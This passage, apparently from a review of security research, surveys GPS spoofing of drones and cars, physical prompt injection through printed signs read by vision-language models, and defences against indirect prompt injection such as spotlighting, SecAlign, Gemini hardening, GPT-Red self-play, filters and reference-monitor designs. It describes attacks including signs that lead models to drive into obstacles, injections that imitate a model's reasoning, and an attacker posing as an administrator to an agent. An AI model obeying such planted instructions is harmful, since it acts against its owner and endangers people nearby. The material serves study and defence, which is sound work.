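Control-invariant detection and SAVIOR are two well-known detectors built on this idea. Both use the commands sent to the motors to estimate where a vehicle should be, and compare the result with GPS. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, describe both detectors as highly effective on small drones and rovers when the attacker wants a large deviation.

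Cars are harder to protect in this way. When the same researchers adapted SAVIOR to a self-driving car, it raised so many false alarms that its results were close to random guessing. High speeds and curved roads make a car's motion difficult to model accurately, and a sideways error of less than half a metre can take it out of its lane, whereas a drone crossing an open field can tolerate several metres.

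Physical models of the vehicle are also little help in predicting what its lidar and cameras will detect, because other road users move independently. Developers therefore use looser rules for these sensors, such as that a solid object should hide whatever is behind it and should not vanish between scans. *ADoPT* (2023) describes several systems of this type. One, PercepGuard, checks whether an object's movement fits its label, which could expose a car that an attacker has disguised as a pedestrian. Another predicts how objects should move between lidar scans. According to *ADoPT*, such systems depend on recognition software that can miss small objects, such as pedestrians and cyclists, so its own detector looks for inconsistencies in the raw lidar points.

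After an alarm, the machine can ignore the suspect sensor and navigate by its model, but the model's errors accumulate, and earlier recovery methods relied on a human operator taking over soon. Those methods also did not account for the rules of the vehicle's mission, so a drone might avoid a crash by flying somewhere it was not allowed to go. *SpecGuard* (2024) addresses this second weakness by learning a recovery policy through trial and error, with rewards for complying with the mission's specifications. It also reconstructs the vehicle's state to reduce the effect of the false readings. In simulation, it had twice the recovery success rate of five earlier techniques and five times their compliance with the mission's specifications. On real vehicles, it added 13.6% to 15.3% to the processor's load, which seems acceptable.

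### Small errors in a swarm

Yao and colleagues point out that most defences for single drones ignore GPS errors of up to about 10 metres, because normal reception can be that inaccurate. An error of this size is usually safe for one drone in open air, but it may not be for a swarm, whose members send each other their positions and each adjust their flight to make progress, avoid collisions and keep formation.

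In one simulation, five drones are making a delivery and the fifth is about to pass an obstacle on its right. An attacker spoofs only the fourth drone's position, causing it to drift to the right. This widens the gap between the two drones, so the fifth drone's software steers it closer to the fourth to restore the formation. This correction outweighs the one steering it around the obstacle, and the fifth drone hits the obstacle. The spoofed drone doesn't, which makes the cause hard to trace. Authenticating the messages between the drones doesn't help, because the false position comes from a real member of the swarm.

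The researchers built a program that searches for such attacks before a mission. Its average success rate in finding one was 60.2% with one swarm control algorithm and 86.5% with another, and rose with swarm size and GPS error. The tests were all in simulation, and the attacker needs to know the swarm's route and control algorithm. Swarm designers can use the same search to find dangerous settings, then change the weight that each drone gives to avoiding obstacles.

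### Drift with Devil and the replies to it

Most self-driving cars combine readings from several sensors into one position estimate, a technique called sensor fusion. Many people expected fusion to defeat GPS spoofing, because GPS is only one of the inputs. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen and colleagues tested this on the fusion software in Apollo, the self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The software combines data from GPS, lidar and motion sensors and is normally accurate to about 5 cm.

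Apollo uses a Kalman filter, a method that predicts the car's position from its motion sensors and then corrects the prediction with each GPS or lidar reading. It also estimates how uncertain its prediction is. For a single coordinate, let P be the variance of the prediction (its standard deviation squared) and R the variance of the reading. The filter corrects its prediction by a share K of the residual r:

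K = P / (P + R)

Before doing so, it tests whether the reading is an outlier, and rejects or limits the correction if

r² / (P + R) > 3.841

If the noise follows a normal distribution, honest readings exceed this threshold one time in twenty.

Suppose the prediction and the reading each have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The filter then accepts readings up to 0.55 m from its prediction and moves halfway towards them. If poor lidar matching raises the prediction's standard deviation to 1 m, the filter accepts readings up to 2 m away and moves 96% of the way towards them. This is sensible when the readings are genuine, because a precise measurement should outweigh an uncertain estimate. But it also gives a spoofer the most influence when the car's other information is poor.

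The researchers first calculated the strongest possible attack from each point in a recorded drive. In 71% of cases even this attack moved the estimate by less than 50 cm, too little to push the car off the road, so fusion did help. In a few cases, though, the error grew exponentially. The false GPS readings came to dominate the estimate, and the filter then rejected the accurate lidar readings as outliers. The researchers call this the take-over effect.

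An outsider cannot see when the filter is uncertain, so the FusionRipper attack begins by testing for it. The attacker follows the car and applies a small, constant sideways error, then increases it quickly if the car's movement suggests that the filter is vulnerable. On six recorded drives, with up to two minutes per attempt, the attack could force the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These figures use the best settings for each drive, chosen with hindsight. With settings found beforehand by trial runs, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%. Random spoofing achieved only 3.7% and 0.2% on one of the drives.

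The evidence is limited because the researchers inserted false positions into recorded data and a simulator rather than transmitting signals to a moving car. They also assumed that the attacker could track the car to within centimetres. But the result undermines the hope that combining sensors is enough protection on its own. The filter averages its inputs according to their expected accuracy and does not allow for the possibility that an attacker has falsified one of them.

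Some of the same researchers published a defence, LD³, in the 2023 paper that tested SAVIOR. It uses the lane markings that the car's cameras already detect. These show how far the car is from the centre of its lane, which is what the attack changes. Apollo's fusion software did not use them because they don't identify the street the car is on. LD³ compares the distance measured from the markings with the one that the fused position implies. If the two disagree too much, the car stops in its lane. While it is stopping, the software gives less weight to whichever source would steer it further to the side.

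Shen and colleagues report that LD³ detected every FusionRipper attack in their recorded drives before the car touched the lane boundary, with no false alarms. A full-sized test chassis running LD³ stopped in the centre of its lane. Without LD³, the chassis left the lane and they had to stop it by hand. Two adaptive tests make the result more convincing. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence could avoid detection only by keeping the deviation too small to achieve the attack's goals, and a known attack on lane detection did not prevent a safe stop.

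LD³ needs lane markings, which junctions often lack. However, FusionRipper's attacker can't choose where the filter will be vulnerable, and only 15 of 1,813 attack starting points reached the goal on a stretch without markings. More seriously, the researchers did not consider someone who attacks the position estimate and the lane detection together, which they thought too difficult at present.

### What researchers have not tested

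Zhang and colleagues found the same gap across the field, with only four of 59 published attacks on object detection or position estimates tested against a system that fuses several sensors. Many of the other 55 may be less dangerous than they appear, since a car hidden from the lidar might still be visible to the camera. Without such tests, nobody knows how well fusion resists them.

Laboratory systems also tend to be simpler than the software used on the road. Researchers often connect one program that detects objects to another that predicts their movement, and attack the pair. Apollo chooses between several prediction methods and may not predict the movement of a nearly stationary object. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore work in the laboratory but fail against Apollo.

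The systematisation lists 12 kinds of attack that researchers have barely examined. Several of them combine methods, such as false satellite signals with sound aimed at the motion sensors, or coordinated attacks on camera and lidar (researchers have already built single objects that deceive both). Others use timing. Zhang and colleagues tried three on recorded driving data, inserting the errors directly:

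- They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software discarded the car's history and for a while could not predict its path.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. The fusion software missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
- They shifted the car's own estimated position by less than a metre. The software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

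None of this shows that an attacker could cause the same errors on a road. But a late reading can still be accurate, so a check on each sensor's values might miss the delay. Xiao and colleagues, looking at hardware, similarly conclude that sensor fusion, feedback control and intelligent perception each reduce some attacks, but none is a complete defence.

### Signs planted for machines to read

Zhang and colleagues left out vehicles controlled by large general-purpose models. Some experimental robots now use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to decide what to do. Such a model can handle scenes that nobody programmed for, partly because it can read signs, but an attacker can also use signs to give it instructions.

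*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested a physical form of prompt injection, in which signs are placed where a machine's camera will see them. The attacker needs no access to the vehicle, but the researchers assumed that the attacker could query the same model in advance and knew its developer's instructions. They tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, on three tasks: choosing a rooftop for an emergency landing, deciding what a car should do, and finding a particular police car from a drone.

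An arbitrary sign often failed. In one scene, GPT-4o ignored a sign telling it to proceed while pedestrians were crossing, but obeyed the same word in different colours. The researchers therefore had software search for effective wording and colours, and then tried the resulting signs on images that the search had not used. The success rate here is the share of images for which the model gave the answer that the attacker wanted:

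| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so its results partly reflect ordinary mistakes. GPT-4o made few such mistakes but was easier to manipulate, and the researchers attribute this susceptibility to its better reading ability. If they are right, models that read better could be easier to attack this way unless developers also train them to resist.

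The researchers then printed the signs and tested them with a small robot car whose path was blocked by another vehicle, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o chose to go forward in 4.3% of the images without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the corresponding figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In a separate flight simulation, a drone always landed on a clear roof rather than one covered in debris when neither had a sign. When the researchers put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the debris-covered roof, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

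In its written reasoning during the robot test, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that going forward was safe.

Comparing sensors does not expose this attack. The camera's image is accurate and the sign is really there, so a second camera will show it too and the residual is zero. A lidar could still detect the obstacle, and a separate emergency brake might prevent the crash, but that would limit what the car can do without revealing that someone had manipulated it. Such a limit would not help the drone that follows the wrong car, because the drone is flying normally.

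Burbano and colleagues also doubt that a robot could ignore text or require every instruction to be authenticated. Authentication can work in a home, where the robot knows who may give it orders, but a driverless car on a public road has to obey a stranger holding a sign beside roadworks. They think the machine has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task. They suggest filtering images for planted text and training models to resist it, but they tested neither.

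## Training models and filtering inputs to resist planted instructions

Language model companies already use training and filtering, the two defences that Burbano and colleagues suggested, to protect agents that read email and web pages.

The main attraction of recognising planted instructions is that the agent stays useful. An email agent that recognises one can ignore it and still summarise the rest of the message. A rule against sending email would also prevent the theft, but the agent could then no longer reply to anyone for its owner. Recognition also addresses the confused deputy problem, because a model that has read both the owner's request and the stranger's message has the information to tell whom a command serves. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its own work, argues that training addresses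 the root problem, which is that models confuse trusted instructions with untrusted data.

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions without redesigning the agent. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, point out that a trained model needs no extra computation when it runs. They also found that resistance learned from general questions and answers carried over to agents' tasks. Developers can train each new model on the attacks that beat the last one. However, Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so a more capable model isn't automatically safer.

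### Marking untrusted text

The simplest measures change the model's input rather than the model itself. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to show a model which text came from outside. In each, the developer also tells the model not to obey any instructions in that text.

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted document. An attacker who learns the symbol can add a false ending and write instructions after it.
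- Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so "lunch is at noon" becomes "lunch^is^at^noon". The mark runs through the whole document.
- Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

The Microsoft researchers tested these methods on 1,000 invented documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, more than half of the attacks succeeded. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not harm performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them, but GPT-4 mostly maintained its performance.

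These results are now old, and every attack was a variation on one simple instruction. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to test a version of the defence that wraps tool results in delimiters. Across five static attacks on AgentDojo, the delimiters reduced the average attack success rate only from 33.3% to 29.1% of test scenarios. They made almost no difference against an attack that imitates chat formatting.

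### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can also train the model to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. In an instruction hierarchy, the software labels each part of the input as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a tool, in descending order of authority. Training then rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. In the email agent's case, the stranger's message arrives as tool output, so it ranks below the owner's instructions.

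No separate code enforces this ranking, so its strength depends on the training. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy, but He and colleagues' five static attacks succeeded against it in an average of 47.3% of AgentDojo scenarios.

### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ, an earlier method from some of the *Meta-SecAlign* researchers, resembles the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection. Ordinary code places trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate sections of the input, and prevents text in the data section from breaking out of it. But the model still reads both sections as one sequence, so it has to learn not to follow instructions in the data section. StruQ teaches this by fine-tuning (further training a finished model) on examples that pair an input containing a planted instruction with the correct response.

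*SecAlign* (2024) adds the wrong response as well. In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data. The data says "omelette", followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The preferred response, y₁, is an omelette recipe, and the rejected response, y₂, is an answer about yoga. For the whole input x, training adjusts the model to minimise this loss:

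L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives response y to input x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the recipe has become since training began, and the second does the same for the yoga answer. The loss falls as the gap between them grows. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the original.

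At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, the bracket equals log 4 and, with β set to 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

SecAlign's developers reported a negligible loss of usefulness, but Chen and colleagues found a severe loss when they applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The share of AgentDojo tasks that the model completed without an attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, so its attack success rate of zero meant little. SecAlign's training data had always placed the planted instruction at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. When an AgentDojo task begins, the last instruction is the user's request, and in one example the model answered it with an empty reply.

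*Meta-SecAlign* makes two changes. It places about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and trains on the original model's answers instead of an older model's. The table shows the developers' results on AgentDojo, including models they added in a 2026 revision. Attack success is the share of test scenarios in which a static attack achieved its goal.

| Model and training | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Tasks completed without attack, before | Tasks completed without attack, after |
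|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, SecAlign | 14.7% | 0% | 59.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Meta-SecAlign | 14.7% | 1.9% | 59.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout, Meta-SecAlign | 4.9% | 1.2% | 56.7% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 26.7% | 2.2% | 89.7% | 87.6% |

The large gain in usefulness on Llama-3.3-70B is peculiar to that model. The original often failed to issue a usable command or got stuck repeating one, and the researchers don't know why the training fixed this. The other two models lost about two percentage points, which is probably a better guide to the training's usual effect. Small models may lose more. In He and colleagues' tests, the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B completed 29.9% of tasks, compared with 40.2% for the original.

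A model trained this way seems to become better at handling text that contains commands. When Chen and colleagues asked the 70B models to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the trained model succeeded 78.9% of the time and the original 19.8%.

Stronger attacks remain a problem. In a test of simple instructions, an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to search for effective wording succeeded in 98.1% of cases against the original 70B model and 47.1% after Meta-SecAlign training. Other researchers have also defeated Meta-SecAlign with adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection is not solved, and they assume that the agent knows which text to trust. If an owner asks the agent to do whatever the landlord's email says, separating instructions from data no longer determines what the agent should obey.

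### Google's adversarial training

Meta-SecAlign trains on simple, prewritten attacks. Adversarial training uses attacks that already work against the model. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its version "model hardening" and used it to develop Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues describe how they built the training data:

1. They created varied conversations in which an agent uses tools and has access to invented private information.
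2. Automated attackers planted instructions in the retrieved data, and the researchers collected thousands that made the model follow them.
3. For each successful attack, they ran the model again with a warning placed after the untrusted text. They kept the responses that carried out only the user's request.

Google then fine-tuned the model to give those responses without the warning, and added reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

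To test the result, the researchers let three attack methods search for new wording against each model. Two of them, TAP and Actor-Critic, write in ordinary language, and beam search assembles strings of random-looking tokens. An attack succeeded if the agent sent the attacker the user's passport number. The figures are shares of test scenarios, using the best wording that each method found:

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
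|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training reduced attack success rates by an average of 47 percentage points. But the training data included the email tool and not the calendar tool, and the strongest attack method remained almost as effective on the calendar. Beam search, which produces strange-looking strings, almost stopped working on both tools, while the two methods that write in ordinary language still succeeded in at least 40% of scenarios. Finding a highly effective attack on the earlier model had cost less than $10.

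Google also replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks written for Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this static test alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's resistance.

They report no noticeable loss of usefulness, and cite an LMArena score that matched those of other top models at the time. LMArena compares models by which answers people prefer, so the score is weak evidence of whether a hardened agent still finishes its tasks. All these figures date from May 2025 and describe models without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

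### Self-play in GPT-Red

A fixed collection of attacks becomes less useful as the model learns to resist it. OpenAI's answer is to train an attacker and its targets together, so that each improvement in one makes the other's task harder. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that began as a copy of GPT-5.5. A round of training works as follows:

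1. The software selects an ordinary task, a defending model and a place where the attacker may write, such as one email or web page.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, examines the result and revises the attack.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider could not reach.
4. The software inserts the final attack. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and completes the original task.
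5. Training updates both models.

The defender's reward also depends on finishing the task, so refusing to work earns it little. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for GPT-Red as for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models, so most other developers lack the computing power to use the method.

One attack that emerged late in training imitates the defending model's own reasoning notes. The planted text reads as though the model had already decided to act, and the model continues from there. GPT-Red also posed as an administrator to a real agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

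OpenAI then added attacks from GPT-Red to the training of GPT-5.6. The July 2026 results are among the strongest that any developer has reported:

- In an automated exercise modelled on a public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6.
- None of the attacks that people had written for that competition succeeded, after the researchers corrected one grading error.
- GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of direct injections that used fake reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions but not against GPT-Red.

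Results were weaker on the most difficult indirect injections. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the less effective half of a set of attacks and tested it on the more effective half. They also withheld some datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training. The model's success rate as a defender ranged from just over 50% to 89% across these tests, although grading errors and ambiguous cases made a perfect score impossible on some.

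The figure of under 4% comes from testing GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, the same attacker that helped train it. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. They had also trained GPT-Red less on images and multi-turn attacks. These figures measure resistance to attack and don't show how many ordinary tasks the model completes.

### Filters beside the model

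A filter is useful when an agent's owner cannot retrain its model. An input filter such as Meta's Prompt Guard examines each email or tool result and blocks any it classifies as an attack. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, Prompt Guard reduced the success rate of three of five static attacks to almost zero. An attack posing as an important message still succeeded in 20.0% of scenarios, and one that used details of the agent's tools succeeded in 31.2%.

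The filter discarded the entire result whenever it flagged one, including information the agent needed. While under attack, the agent completed an average of 25.5% of its users' tasks with Prompt Guard and 44.5% without it. An attacker who cannot steal anything can therefore still stop the agent from working. Google's Workspace help page describes a more selective response, in which Gemini warns the user when it detects malicious content in an email and sometimes leaves out only that content.

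A second language model can also filter the agent's responses. Shi and colleagues tested two such filters. One checks for signs that the response followed instructions in the retrieved text. The other receives only the user's request and the response, and checks whether the response plausibly follows from the request. Because this filter never receives the retrieved text, instructions planted there cannot influence it directly. Neither filter reliably stopped the attacks.

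Ordinary code can check a response too. Before the email agent sends a reply, a short program can search it for the owner's passport number or for links to unapproved websites. An attacker can't override such a program with planted instructions. Shi and colleagues scored their tests with code that looked for a command sending the private information to the attacker's address, but they knew the address and the format of the number in advance. In ordinary use, the address could be anyone's, and the model might write the number out in words.

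DataSentinel checks untrusted text for attacks before it reaches the main model. It gives the text to a separate model and asks that model to repeat a secret word. If the word is missing from the answer, DataSentinel flags the text as containing an instruction that took over the model. On Qwen3-4B, this reduced the average attack success rate only from 33.3% to 23.4%.

### Why most alarms are false

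Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter detects 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless messages. A million messages would then divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, which is about 1%. Someone who receives 100 messages a day would see about one false alarm a day and about one real attack every 100 days. Most people would soon stop taking the warnings seriously. If the filter blocked messages instead of warning about them, the owner would lose about one genuine email a day.

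Detecting more attacks would hardly help, because a filter that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 9,999 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag only about one harmless message in 10,000. The usual tests are too small to confirm such a low rate. AgentDojo, for example, has only 97 tasks without attacks.

Actual filters can be far worse than the one in this example. Shi and colleagues tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, set to flag 1% of harmless material. Their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because fluent sentences do not receive low probabilities. With the same mix of messages as in the example, fewer than one in 1,000 of the messages this filter flagged would be attacks.

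Model training largely avoids this problem, because a hardened model can ignore a harmless sentence in a newsletter, such as "reply by Friday", without raising an alarm. Ignoring a sentence matters only when the owner wanted the model to act on it. Neither training nor filtering of this kind is designed to catch a false hotel review, because the review contains no instruction.

### Larger collections of attacks

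Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that agents trained on more attacks were easier to hijack. The article is based on *PIPETTE*, by He and colleagues.

The researchers compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each attacker's successful attacks, then repeated the exercise with Llama-3.1-8B. They also compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy correct responses, with reinforcement learning.

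They then tested each copy on 40 AgentDojo scenarios with three kinds of attack that it had not seen. The figures show the share of scenarios in which the most successful attack worked. The last column is for a third attacker, which the researchers built themselves.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
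| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap was large, at 19 hijacked scenarios against 11. The other two gaps were one and two scenarios out of 40. Both agents in the comparison were trained, so the results do not show that training made either one easier to hijack than it would have been without training.

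He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a lack of variety. An automated attacker rewarded for every success has no incentive to abandon a trick that works. For example, it may tell the agent in thousands of attacks that the user's task is already finished. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on these attacks learns to resist many versions of one trick but remains vulnerable to others.

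PIPETTE's attacker earns an additional reward for a new strategy. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software condenses these descriptions into a short list of strategies and updates it regularly. For each attack, the additional reward is

r = s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E measures, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies on the list explain the attack. A reworded version of a known trick has an E close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra. A working attack with a new strategy earns close to the full amount.

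The researchers used the same measure to test how well each collection explained a family of attacks that none of the tools had used. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the early rounds.

PIPETTE also produced the largest collection, 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and the strongest defence, so size itself is not harmful. This overlap makes it harder to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, and the researchers don't claim that low variety is the only cause. The score also depends on a language model's judgement, which nobody has compared with human judgement. OpenAI's experience is consistent with the researchers' explanation, though. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders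 with different weaknesses produced more variety.

Training can also make an agent much less useful. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. PIPETTE's training method is meant to avoid this by teaching the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest text contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The method also rewards individual words in the agent's reasoning and commands, to separate the step that went wrong from the rest.

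He and colleagues tested the complete method against attackers that could revise each attack about 250 times. On Qwen3.6-27B, the more effective of two search methods succeeded in 70% of the 40 scenarios before training and 5% afterwards. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 93.8% to 92.8%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same search method succeeded in 92.5% of the scenarios before training and 10% afterwards. A small model with 4 billion weights generated the attacks, using general instructions not tailored to PIPETTE. The researchers think a larger search might succeed more often.

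## Limiting what a system can do with rules outside the model

Every hardened model in those tests still followed some planted instructions. Other engineers therefore assume that attackers can manipulate any model. They put an action policy between the model and its tools, so that ordinary code allows or blocks each of the model's requests.

The best argument for rules outside the model is that attackers can keep trying. If a trained model resists 99% of planted instructions, an attacker who sends 100 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance that at least one will work. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". If, instead, ordinary code lets the agent send mail only to people in its owner's address book, and the attacker isn't in it, all 100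 emails fail however they are worded, because the code compares addresses and doesn't interpret the text.

Narisetty and colleagues also argue from the history of flaws in which a system mistakes data for commands, such as SQL injection and buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends more data than a program has room for, and the excess overwrites information that controls the program. Engineers dealt with these flaws by changing the structure of their systems, for instance by checking the length of the data and preventing the processor from running it as code, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious data.

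Writing for the NCSC, David C argues that detecting injections, training models to resist them and marking untrusted text all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but he argues that they cannot fully repair a language model, so he calls it "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that anyone whose text reaches the model can use every tool the model can call, and consider the worst that could happen. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should fall to that person's level, so that an agent reading a stranger's email can do no more than the stranger could.

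This is a judgement about current models, not a proof, and training has improved since he wrote it in December 2025. But his recommendation still applies even if training fails only sometimes.

### Ideas from the 1970s

The US Air Force faced a similar problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who could write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's warning that a malicious user could modify the operating system to bypass its controls, because its designers had planned only for accidents. The panel also didn't think that hiring attackers could establish whether a system was secure, because if they failed to break in, the owner still wouldn't know.

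Anderson's remedy was a reference monitor, a component that checks whether a policy allows each attempt to use data or a resource. The monitor must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

An email agent's address check can fail each of these requirements. If the agent also has a browser and the check doesn't cover messages sent through web pages, an attacker can get the agent to send the message that way. If the agent can edit the address book, a planted instruction can get it to add the attacker's address first. If the check is another language model, nobody can verify it. The chip that guarded the Jeep's controls was not tamper-proof, because it accepted unverified software from the head unit.

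*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), turned such ideas into general principles, including least privilege and fail-safe defaults. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any action that no rule permits, so a forgotten rule causes inconvenience instead of a breach. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* also lists economy of mechanism, the principle that simple designs are easier to test.

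In 1977 Ken Biba proposed rules to protect data from corruption. Each program and each piece of data has an integrity level, which represents how far the system trusts it. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. An email agent that acts with its owner's authority could not open a stranger's message at all. His low-water-mark policy lets the program read the data but lowers the program's level:

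i(agent) ← min(i(agent), i(email))

Suppose the owner's request has level 2, a stranger's email has level 1, and sending mail requires level 2. The agent starts at level 2, falls to level 1 when it opens the email, and can no longer send mail. Willison and Bista's rule, which came nearly fifty years later, is much the same. Young notes in *Foundations of Computer Security* that only the strict policy had much lasting influence, but the one in this example suits agents better.

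Even so, it is crude. An agent that has opened one stranger's email can do very little for the rest of the session. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data separately. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts: whether the data is trusted, and who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. For example:

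(trusted, {Ana, Ben, Carla}) ⊔ (untrusted, {Ben, Carla, Dev}) = (untrusted, {Ben, Carla})

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". A summary of these two documents is untrusted, and the agent may send it to Ben or Carla but not to Ana or Dev.

Such labels are harder to use with language models. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced a model's answer, so the cautious choice is to give the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. If the same model reads the owner's email and plans the agent's actions, every action it plans after reading the email is untrusted.

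### Willison's dual-model design

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. The privileged model receives the owner's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

When the owner asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it in a variable, VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. When the privileged model requests it, the controller displays VAR2 to the owner. An instruction planted in the email may spoil the summary, but only the quarantined model reads that instruction, and it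 cannot send anything.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, ordinary code can confirm that its answer is one of them and pass it on. He also wanted strict limits on the links and images that an agent may display, because just loading an image can send private data to the server that hosts it.

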